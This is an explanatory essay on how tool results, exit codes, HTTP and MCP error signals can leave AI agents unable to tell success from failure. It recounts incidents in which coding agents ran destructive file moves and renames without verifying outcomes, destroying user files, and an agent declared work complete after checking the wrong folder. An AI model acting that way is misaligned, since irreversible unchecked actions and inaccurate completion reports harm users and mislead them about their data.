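# Designing tool interfaces that surface ambiguity to AI agents

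## What does an AI agent learn from a tool call?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Its actions are tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to run a command or change a record in a database. The program returns a tool result, often no more than a few lines of text. Programmers wrote many of these programs before agents existed, for people at a terminal and for scripts whose writers already knew what each command would do. The returned text can be the same whether a command succeeded or failed. A person usually finds out which happened by other means, but an agent often has only the text.

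### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a message to the user, ending the turn, or a tool call.

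A tool call is only text. To read a file, the model writes the name of a tool, `shell`, and an argument, `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt, with a shared identifier linking them. It then sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one turn.

Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each one includes the conversation so far. The model receives information about what happened on the machine only if the harness or a tool adds it to that text. Otherwise, the prompt might omit that another process deleted a folder, or that a command took four minutes instead of the usual one second.

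The model may also not keep all of the text, because it can take in only so much at once (its context window) and a long task fills that window. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what goes into the model's context. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the old history. The harness can also add text. For example, Claude Code inserts a note when a file that the model read earlier has since changed on disk. Without the note, the model would have only the old copy in its context.

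Tools can act on information that they never return to the agent. *EviCraft* (2026) notes that many agents that play the video game Minecraft collect materials by calling helper routines, which search all the map data the game has loaded without checking whether the player's character could see the block. A routine can therefore head for ore behind solid rock. The system as a whole acts on anything that either the model or the interface reads. A tool may have the one fact that would settle the agent's next step and leave it out of the result.

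### The channels of a result

A Unix program normally starts with one stream for input, one for output (standard output) and one for diagnostic or error messages (standard error), according to Linux man-pages' *stdin* (2025). When the program ends, it returns an exit code from 0 to 255. GNU's *Exit Status*, part of the manual for the Bash command shell, explains that zero means success and any other code means failure, with a few special values such as 127 for a command that the shell could not find. Web servers similarly return a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s indicate success, those in the 400s a fault in the request and those in the 500s a fault on the server.

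The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is newer than all of these. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard for connecting AI applications (clients) with servers that offer them data and tools. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July count (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP tool result contains text or other content, optional structured data, and a flag named `isError`.

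Whether a model learns about a failure in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) depends on the type of error. A tool execution error is returned as an ordinary result with an error flag set, and the MCP specification says that clients should pass it to the model. A protocol error means that there was a problem with the request itself. The specification says that clients may pass this to the model too, but *Errors*, a guide for the project's TypeScript library, describes it as an error "the model never sees".

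Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change proposal that the project has since adopted, shows why it matters whether an error message reaches the model. In its example, a flight-booking tool requires a departure date in the future. The model supplies a well-formed date in a past year, and the server rejects it with an explanation that reaches the client but not the model. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically repeated the same request three times in this situation. The proposal's remedy was to report invalid arguments as tool execution errors, which do reach the model. This required no change to any model.

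The same dependence on text affects tasks that take several calls. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that keeps a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier for it, and the model has to copy that identifier into every later call. If a summary of the earlier calls omits it, the basket still exists on the server, but the agent can no longer refer to it unless another tool lists the baskets.

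None of these channels has to describe what a call changed in the world. An exit code of zero indicates how a program ended, but not which files are now different. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for office and software work, recommends that tool responses indicate what changed, so that the agent can decide whether to continue or recover.

### A person at the same terminal

Someone who copies a folder to an external drive and gets no output has other ways to judge whether the copy worked. She can glance at the file window open next to the terminal. She may notice that the command finished suspiciously fast, or remember that she unplugged the drive half an hour ago. Because she doesn't need standard output for any of this, the programmer could leave out a confirmation message and she would hardly miss it. An agent can check too, but the model has to choose to make another tool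 call, and the result takes up more room in the context.

Printing everything a tool could report has drawbacks. People can skip text they don't need, but a model uses memory and computation on every line, and distracting material can make its work worse. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *SWE-agent* and named the layer between model and machine the agent-computer interface. They treated language models as a new category of user, with their own abilities and limits, and built a coding agent on that basis. It solved more tasks than an agent with only the Linux shell. Their harness kept the last five observations in full and cut each older one to a single line, so the agent had to pick up what it needed from a result fairly soon.

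### Operational ambiguity

Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The payment may have gone through before the reply was lost, or it may never have gone through. The timeout message is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it whether it needs to send the payment again or would be duplicating it.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity and gives it an exact definition. Take two histories, h and h′, that differ in the outside world. Write O(h) for what the interface has shown the agent over the course of h, and S(h) for the set of next actions that are safe after h and consistent with the task. The interface is operationally ambiguous between the two histories when

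O(h) = O(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅.

A tool call's result is ambiguous when two possible situations give the agent the same observation and no single next action is safe in both. Both conditions are needed. An agent that downloads a file doesn't have to know which of two identical servers sent it, because the next step is the same. If the observations differ, the agent can tell the situations apart, though it may still choose the wrong action.

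The definition implies that no agent can guarantee the right action in both histories. An agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action, takes the observation as input. If the observations are equal, a deterministic policy picks the same action after h and h′. No action belongs to both safe sets, so that action is wrong in at least one of the histories. A random policy can't guarantee the right action either. If it picks an action from S(h) with probability p and one from S(h′) with probability q, then p + q is at most 1 because the sets don't overlap, so in at least one history the agent acts correctly no more than half the time. This result holds regardless of the model's size, its training or how long it spends reasoning.

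The strict condition holds less often than the payment example suggests, because many systems let the agent check what happened. If the agent can query the payment by its number, the query is a safe next step after both histories, so the two sets overlap and the impossibility result no longer applies. The agent still has to know that it should check, and the check has to return the current state. Wang's informal description includes this weaker case, since it also covers distinctions that the interface leaves "insufficiently actionable". The strict condition is for tools that offer no check, or one that reads stale data. Wang also notes that not every agent failure is a lack of information.

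An interface can remove the ambiguity in two ways, one for each half of the definition. It can show which state holds, so that O(h) and O(h′) are no longer equal. For example, it can offer a job status that the agent can query, or a check of the postcondition, which is the state that should hold after the action. The check must read the system itself rather than repeat the first reply. Alternatively, the interface can make one next action safe in both histories, so that S(h) and S(h′) overlap. If the payment server recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once, the agent can resend the payment after any timeout. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that it leaves the same state whether the server receives the request once or several times. A write that goes through only if the record is still at the version the agent last read is also safe in both histories.

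With the second remedy, the agent still doesn't know what happened on the first attempt. The server, like the Minecraft routines, uses a fact that the model never receives. That is enough to get the bill paid, but if the user wants to know whether the first attempt worked, somebody has to read the state.

### A lock that always returns "OK"

An agent closes a shop every night by sending the command `lock` to the door. The bolt locks on 95% of nights and jams on the other 5%. The command returns "OK" in both cases because it confirms only that the motor received the signal. The agent should send a guard if the bolt jams and finish otherwise.

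By Bayes' rule, the chance of a jam given "OK" is 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05, the same as before the call, so the result contains no information about the bolt. Over 1,000 nights, an agent that always finishes leaves 50 doors open, and one that always sends the guard sends him on 950 unnecessary trips.

Suppose each guard trip counts as a loss of 1 and each night with the door open as a loss of 100. Always finishing without sending the guard then gives an average loss of 5 a night, and always sending the guard gives a loss of 1. A good model that knows the jam rate therefore sends the guard every night, and it can't do better without more information. Adding a bolt sensor's reading to the tool result can reduce the loss, by an amount that depends on the sensor's accuracy. With a perfect sensor, the guard goes out on 50 nights in 1,000, for an average loss of 0.05. A sensor that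 misses one jam in ten but gives no false alarms lowers the average loss to 0.545, which is only about half of the possible reduction.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) generalizes this arithmetic. An agent's return equals the ceiling of its harness, which is the best return any policy could earn there, minus the policy's mismatch, which is what it loses through its own worse decisions. The paper's formula also subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which the shop example doesn't need. Training changes only the mismatch, while changing the harness can change both terms. With the plain "OK", the ceiling is −1. A careless model that always finishes earns −5, so its mismatch is 4, and a better model can recover those 4. The remaining 0.95 has to come from the sensor.

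A better command can also help. Suppose a second push always frees a jammed bolt, and `lock` does nothing to a door that is already locked. The agent can then send the command twice every night and leave no door open, without learning on which nights the bolt jammed. If the lock instead had a single button that toggles the bolt, pressing it twice every night would leave 950 doors open.

A better model does help when the context contains a clue. If the bolt jams mostly in frost and the agent has the weather report, it can send the guard only on cold nights and avoid most of the trips, though it is still guessing about any given night. A better model can also report more carefully. "The command returned OK, but I have no reading from the bolt" is true whether or not the bolt jammed. One of the three models in Wang's tests was already this cautious in its reports, so it gained nothing from an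 added check.

Richer results don't automatically help the model at hand, however. Mu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the contents and the optimal decisions were unchanged. In another test, they let the model make two clicks in one step. This raised the best achievable performance but lowered the model's success rate at first, and the new harness outperformed the old one only after further training. The model has only about two billion parameters, so the drop from reordering the fields may be a different size in larger models. But testing a new result format on one fixed model measures the format and the model's habits together.

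### Vague instructions are a different problem

The instruction "Lock up the shop" can itself be unclear, because it may or may not include the storeroom. The owner knows which, and the agent can find out by asking. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts three attempts to give Claude Code a good way to ask questions. The first added questions to the tool that presents a plan, which muddled the questions with the plan. The second relied on a special text format, which the model produced unreliably. The third was a separate tool that displays the questions and halts the loop until the user answers. In MCP, a server can similarly respond to a call by requesting confirmation or a missing parameter, and the client then retries the call with the user's answer attached.

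Unclear tool descriptions are a separate problem. *Work Agents* points out that they lead to wrong calls even when the agent has picked the right operation. Operational ambiguity can arise after a clear instruction and a correct call. The owner at home knows which doors she meant, but she doesn't know whether the bolt slid into place. If the agent asks her whether the door locked, she will have to drive to the shop to check.

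## What can an agent conclude when a command prints nothing?

The Unix command `mkdir reports` creates a folder and prints nothing. If it fails, it prints an error message, so people who know the command assume it worked when they see no output, and they are usually right. An agent can draw the same conclusion, but several other events also produce an empty result, and some of them call for a different next step.

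### The rule of silence

Under a Unix convention called the rule of silence, a program with nothing interesting or surprising to report should print nothing. Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming* describes it as one of the oldest and most persistent Unix design rules. Raymond traces it to the printing terminals of 1969, which were so slow that every unnecessary line wasted the user's time. Screens removed that problem, but he thinks there are still good reasons for programs to be terse.

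One reason for this silence is that users often join Unix programs with a pipe, which passes the output of one program to the next as input. Doug McIlroy, who proposed pipes, advised programmers in 1978 to expect the output of every program to become the input of another, and to keep extraneous information out of it. The command `grep -l TODO *.py` lists the files that contain the word TODO, and a pipe can send that list to a program that opens each file. If `grep` ended its list with "Search complete", the second program would try to open a file of that name. The Art of Unix Programming's *Silence Is Golden* makes this argument against programs that mix status messages into their output.

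The other reason is to save human attention, which LINFO's *The Rule of Silence* says programmers should treat as valuable. The build program `make` breaks the rule by printing each command before running it. The GNU Automake manual, in *Make is verbose by default*, says this can help explain a failure, but that so much output can also hide warnings and errors.

Both reasons apply only partly to agents. A model also benefits when programs leave out useless lines. But the last program in a chain sends its output to the model, not to another program, so printing a confirmation there breaks nothing. Earlier programs could print their confirmations to standard error, which an ordinary pipe doesn't carry.

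The rule also leaves open what counts as needless output. In *cron in sunos 4.0*, a 1989 Usenet discussion, one participant asked what had happened to the Unix principle that programs should never be needlessly chatty. Another replied that people with "bogus notions" of what was needless had "greatly misapplied" it, and suggested asking why a program prints a message before silencing it. Under LINFO's wording, a program should be silent only when it has nothing surprising, interesting or useful to report. Confirmation that a folder now exists may be useful to an agent about to move 50 files into it, even if a person who typed `mkdir` wouldn't need it.

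### What an empty result can mean

Each command below can leave an agent with no text at all. The exit code separates some of the cases.

| What happened | Example | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| The command did its work | `mkdir reports` creates the folder | 0 |
| There was nothing to do | `mkdir -p reports` runs when the folder already exists | 0 |
| A search found nothing | `grep old_name app.py` matches no line | 1 |
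| The important part never ran | `find . -name '*.tmp' -exec rm {} \;` matches no file, so `rm` never starts | 0 |
| The work is still going on | `python3 server.py &` starts a server in the background | 0 |
| The command failed with its errors hidden | `cp a.txt backup/ 2>/dev/null` runs when `a.txt` doesn't exist | 1 |
| The harness lost the output | Any command | Varies |

Some of these differences don't matter. An agent that needs a `reports` folder can go ahead whether `mkdir -p` created it or found it there. The `find` command is riskier because if the agent mistypes the pattern as `*.tpm`, nothing matches, `rm` never starts, and the result looks just like a successful clean-up. In the `cp` example, the agent caused the silence itself by discarding error messages with `2>/dev/null`.

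Even a familiar command is hard to interpret when the harness loses its output. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, one developer reported that in some coding tools the model didn't detect that a terminal command had failed, and that others cut the output so short that it was useless.

Even a rare fault of this kind can cause many errors. Suppose an agent searches a codebase for each of 1,000 functions and deletes any function whose search comes back empty. One function in ten is unused, and the harness loses the output of one search in a hundred. The search comes back empty for all 100 unused functions, and also for 9 of the 900 functions in use because the harness lost their matches. The agent therefore deletes 109 functions, about 8% of which were in use. An agent should trust empty results less when true ones are rarer. If only one function in a hundred were unused, about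 half of the deletions would be wrong.

`grep` returns 0 if it finds a match and 1 if it doesn't, so if a plain search returns 0 but the agent receives no text, the output was lost. `find` returns 0 whether or not it finds anything, so its exit code can't be used this way. The agent can instead add a marker, as in `find . -name '*.tmp'; echo finished`. If only "finished" comes back, the search probably ran and found nothing. If "finished" is missing too, either the command didn't reach its end or the harness lost the text.

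An agent can also mistake silence for failure. Another developer in the frontpage discussion used Claude Sonnet in VS Code, where the agent often failed to pick up the output of its own tests. It assumed that passing tests had failed and tried one simpler approach after another until it could read a result. This wasted time and tokens. Rerunning a test usually does no damage, but repeating a command that appends a line to a file or sends an email would leave a duplicate.

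### When a successful move destroys a file

Sometimes a command succeeds, prints nothing and does something other than what the agent intended. On Linux, `mv notes.txt ../archive` moves the file into the folder `archive` in the parent directory. If that folder doesn't exist, the same command moves the file to the parent directory and renames it `archive`. It prints nothing and returns zero in both cases. If the agent then runs `mv plan.txt ../archive` after the file was renamed, it overwrites the notes with the plan, normally without a message.

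Linux prevents this when one command names several files. As a participant in the frontpage discussion showed, `mv a b c ../notexist` stops with an error, because `mv` can only move several files into a folder that exists. An agent that moves the files one at a time loses this protection.

A Cursor user described a loss of this kind in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script for the bash shell, but it ran in zsh. By default, the two shells store the text a pattern captures in differently named variables, so a bash script running in zsh can read an empty variable and give many files the same new name. Each file then overwrites the one before. According to the user, the agent didn't check for duplicate names beforehand or count the files before or after. The user found no local snapshots to recover from. Counting the files would have revealed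 the loss, and checking for duplicate names before the first rename would have prevented it.

Small changes to the command make the mistake visible or harmless. A slash at the end of the destination, as in `../archive/`, makes `mv` fail if the folder doesn't exist. So does the option `-t`, which always treats the destination as a folder. With `--no-clobber`, the command won't overwrite an existing file. The option `-v` prints each move, which in the example would show that `notes.txt` had become `../archive` and not `../archive/notes.txt`, but the agent would have to notice the difference. All of these help only if the agent includes them in the command.

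### The Gemini CLI incident

The best-known case of an agent misjudging a command that printed nothing happened in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a folder of earlier experiments with Claude Code. Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity company, described himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the folder's files into "anuraag_xyz project".

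WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts what followed. The agent noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, treated the folder as created, and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `..` means the parent folder. The command left the subfolders behind, so the agent tried to move those separately. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, adds in *Remediation* that the agent then listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete.

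Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move, but the agent couldn't find the files. In its last message, it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It also said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the incident to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report (number 4586 in the Gemini CLI project) and his record of the session.

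Gupta then argued that `mkdir` had failed, so the destination folder didn't exist and Windows `move` gave each file the missing folder's name. Each file would then have overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. He warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had written the analysis with the help of AI. WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database both repeat his account, so neither is independent evidence for it.

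Gupta's explanation is partly sound. According to tldr's *move*, a page from a community collection of command examples, the command renames a file when the target isn't an existing folder. Gupta cited Microsoft for this behaviour, but Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't discuss missing destinations. It does say that `move` asks before overwriting an existing file, unless the command runs inside a batch script or the user has turned the prompt off. A series of silent overwrites would need one of those exceptions.

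Commenters on frontpage raised a more basic objection. One wrote that `move` with a wildcard and a missing destination folder stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" and overwrites nothing. Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. These accounts contradict each other, but both imply that the files don't overwrite one another. A third pointed out that, if Gupta's explanation were right, one file would survive under the missing folder's name, and that the output in his record shows no such file.

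The agent's own explanation is no better supported. A commenter in the discussion *Another AI fail* found it implausible because moving files into a missing folder should produce an error, and an agent with a log of its commands should know where it sent the files. The agent composed its confession from text already in its context, without new information about the disk, so the confession isn't evidence that `mkdir` failed. A commenter on frontpage suspected that the files had reached a new folder in the parent directory and that the agent had then searched the wrong place. That would fit `mkdir` printing nothing, but not Gupta's failure to find the folder.

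The record shows that the agent called `mkdir`, ran `move` commands to a folder it hadn't checked, listed the old folder, and ran a search that failed, in that order. The claims that `mkdir` failed and that `move` overwrote files are inferences. Running the same commands on the same version of Windows would probably show what `move` did.

It is also unclear whether missing output caused the model's mistake. Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, a copy of the tool's earlier documentation, lists standard output, standard error, any error message and the exit code among what a call returns. If `mkdir` failed in the ordinary way, the result contained an error message and a nonzero exit code, and the model overlooked them. If the result was empty with an exit code of zero, either the folder existed at that moment or something between Windows and the model misreported the outcome. Most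 retellings assume that `mkdir` failed, but they don't establish whether the model received an error or an empty result.

Whichever of these accounts is right, the agent checked the wrong folder. An empty source folder shows only that the files have left, not whether they arrived safely or overwrote one another. The agent should carry on in the first case and stop in the second. Listing the destination would have shown which had happened. If the agent couldn't look there, it shouldn't have moved the only copies of the files there.

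Windows users of Gemini CLI now have a somewhat safer `move` command. According to the later documentation, *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, Gemini CLI runs Windows commands in PowerShell instead of the older command prompt. In PowerShell, `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, if a user moves several files to a missing folder, the command renames the first file to the folder's name and then displays an error that this file already exists. The first file still gets the wrong name, but the agent sees an error instead of no output. A successful `Move-Item` still prints nothing by default, but with the `-PassThru` option it returns an object representing the moved item.

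### Filling the silence

A harness can also replace an empty result with a message. SWE-agent, the coding agent from Yang and colleagues, gives the model this one: "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." The message lets the model distinguish an empty result from output that the harness left out.

The harness hasn't checked whether the first half of the sentence is true. SWE-agent's code picks the message by testing whether the output is empty after removing spaces and line breaks, and it doesn't check the exit code. A `grep` search without a match gets the message, and so does the failed `cp` command in the table, whose error messages the agent had discarded.

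The command `test -d build` checks whether a folder called `build` exists. It prints nothing either way and gives the result only through its exit code, which is 0 if the folder exists and 1 if it doesn't. Under SWE-agent's rule, the model sees "ran successfully" in both cases, so it may wrongly conclude that a missing folder exists. It can print the exit code by adding `; echo $?`, but it has to know that the message doesn't reflect that code.

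Nobody has shown how often this message misleads a model. Yang and colleagues compared versions of SWE-agent with different editors, search tools, file viewers and amounts of history, but they didn't test the agent without the message, so its effect on the agent's success is unknown. It may well help on balance, since most commands that print nothing in a coding session probably succeed. The second half of the message, that the command produced no output, is at least true of the text that reached the harness.

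Later harnesses pass on the exit code. Both versions of the Gemini CLI documentation include it and advise checking it along with standard error. Qwen Code, another command-line coding agent, returns separate fields for the two output streams, the exit code and any signal that ended the process. Its definition marks the exit code as optional, so a model may still receive a result without one. mini-SWE-agent, the successor to SWE-agent from the same group, puts the return code at the top of each result, so the model gets a 0 or a 1 from `test -d build` even though the command prints nothing.

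By contrast, the command tool description in the small project atloop defines success by the content of standard error, not the exit code, on the grounds that many commands return zero even with errors. That concern is reasonable, but standard error is no safer as the only test. `git checkout -b fix` prints "Switched to a new branch" to standard error when it succeeds, and `test -d build` prints nothing when the folder is missing. The description also advises the model to read both output streams, which would help with the first example but not the second.

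When a command prints nothing, a harness could avoid both mistakes by returning a line such as "No output received. Exit code: 1." This reports what the harness observed and leaves the model to interpret it based on the command it sent. With `grep`, exit code 1 normally means that nothing matched, while with `cp` it means that the copy failed. The line would not have revealed the mistyped `find` pattern, because `find` returns zero even though every temporary file is still in place. The agent has to list the files to catch that error.

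## What does an exit code or a status code prove?

The mistyped `find` command returned zero although it deleted nothing, because an exit code indicates only how a program ended, in terms the program's author chose. To interpret the code, an agent has to know which program it came from, since one line of shell text often runs several, and what the number means for that program.

### The same number in different programs

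Zero means success almost everywhere on Unix, but the other codes vary from program to program. According to the Bash manual, this scheme provides one well-defined way to indicate success and many ways to indicate different failures. Bash itself assigns a few codes, such as 126 for a command that it finds but can't execute, and 128 plus the signal's number for a command terminated by a signal. Each program's developers choose most of the others.

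Even the usual meanings of 0 and 1 have exceptions. GNU lists 14 programs in its core collection that return extra codes or give 0 and 1 a different meaning, including `ls`, `sort` and `test`. Several other common tools return 1 after running exactly as they should:

| Program | Code 0 | Code 1 | Codes for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` (searches text) | Found a match | Found no match | 2 |
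| `diff` (compares files) | Found no differences | Found some differences | 2 |
| `pytest` (runs Python tests) | All collected tests passed | Some tests failed | 3 for an internal error, 4 for wrong usage |
| Robocopy (copies files on Windows) | Copied nothing and met no failure | Copied all files | 8 and above |

GNU's *Invoking diff* describes exit code 2 as "trouble". If an agent edits a copy of a file and compares it with the original, it should get a 1, because a 0 would mean the edit changed nothing. Whether a 1 from `grep` is a good result depends on the search. An agent that has renamed a function and is searching for leftover uses of the old name has finished when `grep` returns 1.

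A command-line option can change the exit code for the same events. According to GNU, `grep` normally returns 2 if an error occurs, such as being unable to open a file. With `-q`, which suppresses output, it returns 0 if it finds a match, even if an error also occurred. That 0 shows that there is a match, but not that `grep` read every file.

Robocopy's exit codes can mislead an agent that treats every nonzero code as a failure. In Microsoft's list, 1 means that Robocopy copied all the files, and 0 means that it copied none because they were already in the destination. After a successful copy, such an agent would see the 1 and run the command again. The second run would return 0, and the agent might tell the user that its retry had fixed a problem, when the first run had already copied all the files.

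Robocopy also adds its exit codes together when more than one applies. It uses 1 for copied files, 2 for extra files in the destination and 4 for mismatched files, so a 7 means that all three apply. Any code of 8 or more means that at least one copy failed. These codes contain more information than most exit codes, but only a reader who knows the scheme can use it. Microsoft's *Robocopy exit codes* explains that if people add Robocopy to an automated deployment without changing the default list of success codes, the deployment can stop with an error after a successful copy.

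Other programs use a nonzero code for partial success. IBM's *Client return codes* describes a Windows storage program that returns 4 when an operation completes successfully but skips some files. Reporting that result as simply a success or a failure would leave out part of what happened.

A test run can also end without failures because it ran no tests. Suppose an agent saves its new tests in `checks.py`. By default, pytest collects tests only from files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test`, so it skips this one. If there are no other tests, pytest returns 5, which means it collected none, according to its *Exit codes* page. A script that accepts only 0 will therefore stop. The same page recommends a plugin for people who want a different code in this case, so an empty run may return 0 in some projects. A run in which every test passed can also return a nonzero code, 6, if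 it exceeded a limit on warnings.

### A failed test run that returns zero

Suppose an agent has changed a program that has 200 tests, and three of them now fail. The agent wants to upload its work if the tests pass, and it wants to keep the test output short. It sends this command:

`pytest | tail -n 5 && git push`

Here `tail` prints only the last five lines of the output from `pytest`. With `&&`, the shell runs `git push`, which uploads the code, only if everything before it succeeded.

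`pytest` runs the tests and returns 1 because three failed. `tail` prints its five lines successfully and returns 0. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, the exit code of a pipeline is normally that of its last command, so the shell discards the 1, keeps the 0, and runs `git push`. The five lines returned to the model include "3 failed, 197 passed", but by then the broken code is already on the server.

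The pipeline returns the same code in several other situations:

| What happened | Code from `pytest` | Code from the pipeline | Code with `pipefail` |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tests failed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `pytest` found no tests | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| `pytest` isn't installed | 127 | 0 | 127 |

Without `pipefail`, a pipeline's exit code comes from its last command, so piping the test output into another command can hide a test failure. The output text may still reveal the problem, but `&&` checks only the exit code, as does any harness that uses the code to label results as successes or failures.

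After the command `set -o pipefail`, a pipeline returns 0 only if every command in it returned 0. Otherwise, it returns the code of the rightmost command that failed. The agent has to turn the option on before the pipeline starts, because the shell uses the setting in force at that point, according to The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems. If the harness opens a new shell for every call, the agent has to set the option in each call.

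Weeks's *Add set -o pipefail* proposed the option for POSIX in 2013. Weeks argued that it was indispensable for reliable scripts because most pipelines in scripts are written with the expectation that every command will succeed. The Korn shell had offered the option since 1998, but POSIX did not include it until the 2024 edition.

Part of the delay came from real difficulties that other participants raised in response to Weeks. One concerned commands such as `grep ERROR big.log | head -n 1`, which prints the first matching line. Once `head` has that line, it exits and closes the pipe. If `grep` is still writing, the system normally stops it with signal 13, and its exit code is 141. With `pipefail` on, the pipeline then returns 141 even though the agent received the line it asked for. Whether this happens depends on timing, so the same command might succeed on an idle machine and fail on a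 busy one.

Another participant pointed out that `pipefail` doesn't show which command failed. If a download times out, the program that reads the download may also fail, with an error about an unexpected end of file. The pipeline then returns the second program's code, which doesn't indicate the timeout. Bash stores every command's code in the `PIPESTATUS` variable, which an agent can print immediately after the pipeline.

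An exit code can also be lost when a command contains no pipe. Under The Open Group's POSIX rules, commands joined by semicolons return the code of the last one. A loop that runs the tests in ten folders returns the result from the tenth, and a loop with nothing to go through returns 0. The marker `; echo finished` helps an agent detect lost output, but it also replaces the original command's code with that of `echo`.

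The agent in the example can avoid all this by not using a pipe. It can write the test output to a file, print the code and then read the end of the file:

`pytest > log.txt 2>&1; echo "pytest returned $?"; tail -n 5 log.txt`

The result is six lines long and includes the exit code from `pytest` as text. The agent can read those lines before deciding whether to upload.

### Status codes on the web

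Web requests have a similar problem, because the status code and the body of a reply can come from different layers of software. A server may handle a request and return 200, while the application behind it rejects the action and explains this in the body. Slack's API normally works this way. A request to post in a channel that doesn't exist returns status 200 with a body that contains `"ok": false` and the name of the error. A tool that checks only the status code would wrongly report that it had posted the message.

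A code in the 200s can also mean that the work isn't finished. The 2014 version of the HTTP standard, which Duby (2015) quotes in *RFC Errata*, gives three codes for a successful request to delete something. The server should return 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, 204 if it has happened and there is nothing more to report, and 200 if it has happened and the reply describes the outcome.

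A server can answer a delete request with a 204, which means the record is gone, or a 202, which means the deletion is still pending. Both can arrive with an empty body, so if the tool passes only the body to the model, the agent can't tell which one happened. The difference matters if the agent's next step is to create a new record under the same customer number.

A 202 also leaves the agent without a guaranteed way to find out what happened later. *202 Accepted*, a guide to the code for web developers, notes that HTTP has no standard method for this. A server might email the user when the job ends, or offer an address where the client can check the job's status. In the guide's example, that address is in a header, which is separate from the reply's body. A tool that returns only the code and the body would leave the agent without that address.

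Code 207 comes from WebDAV, an extension of HTTP for managing files on a server, and means that the response body contains a separate status for each item. If an agent asks a server to update 50 files and two of them are locked, the server can return 207 and list 48 successes and two failures in the body. Many programs check only whether a code is in the 200s, so they would count this as a success. They would also count it as a success if all 50 updates had failed, because WebDAV allows 207 in that case too.

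### Errors inside an MCP result

MCP servers also report tool errors inside successful replies by setting the `isError` flag. Software that checks only whether the reply succeeded will miss these errors.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) divides errors by whether the model can probably fix them. Failures of an outside service, invalid values and broken business rules belong in a result with the error flag. Unknown tools and malformed requests are protocol errors, which clients may keep from the model. If an agent uses the identifier of an expired shopping basket, for example, the server should explain this in a flagged result so that the model can create a new basket.

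The absence of the flag proves less than its presence. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library sets `isError` automatically when a tool's code stops with an exception, the usual way for a program to signal an error internally. But many programmers catch exceptions themselves. If a programmer catches a failed database connection and returns "Could not connect" as a normal result, the flag stays off. The model may understand the message, but a harness that uses the flag to count errors or trigger retries will treat the call as a success.

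A client can produce errors itself, such as a timeout message when it stops waiting after 60 seconds. MCP assigns no standard code to these local errors, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns developers to keep them distinguishable from server errors if both use the same format. Unlike a server error, a local timeout doesn't show that the server received anything.

### An audit of 21 failures

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, tested how much a program can learn from a failed MCP result alone. He drew 54 software projects at random from MCP's official registry, in fixed numbers for each type of package. Fifteen advertised a server reachable over the internet, and ten of those accepted a connection. He then caused failures that were unlikely to do harm by calling tools that didn't exist, supplying text where a tool required a number, and sending invalid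 values of the right type.

This produced 21 failures: ten for nonexistent tools, seven for wrong types, three for invalid values and one for missing authentication. Mehan checked each result against six questions twice, once using only typed fields, such as `isError` and numerical error codes, which ordinary software can act on without interpreting language, and once using the text as well.

| Does the result show... | Typed fields only | Typed fields and text |
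|---|---|---|
| that the call failed? | 18 | 21 |
| what general kind of response is suitable? | 8 | 19 |
| the specific cause? | 0 | 19 |
| which tool, argument or credential to fix? | 0 | 18 |
| a complete correction, ready to send? | 0 | 0 |
| whether and when a retry is safe? | 0 | 0 |

The "general kind of response" is a broad policy such as correcting the request, logging in, waiting, choosing another tool or stopping. The eight results whose typed fields supported such a policy were all protocol errors with the code −32602. The code showed that the request needed correcting, but not whether the cause was an unknown tool, as in five of the results, or a bad argument, as in the other three. Ten more results had only the `isError` flag. The remaining three were what Mehan calls success-shaped errors, in which the text described a failure but no typed field did.

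A client therefore doesn't have to show the model the eight results with the most informative typed fields. Servers also differed in how they reported the same mistake. The specification treats an unknown tool as a protocol error, but only five of the ten calls to nonexistent tools returned the code for that error.

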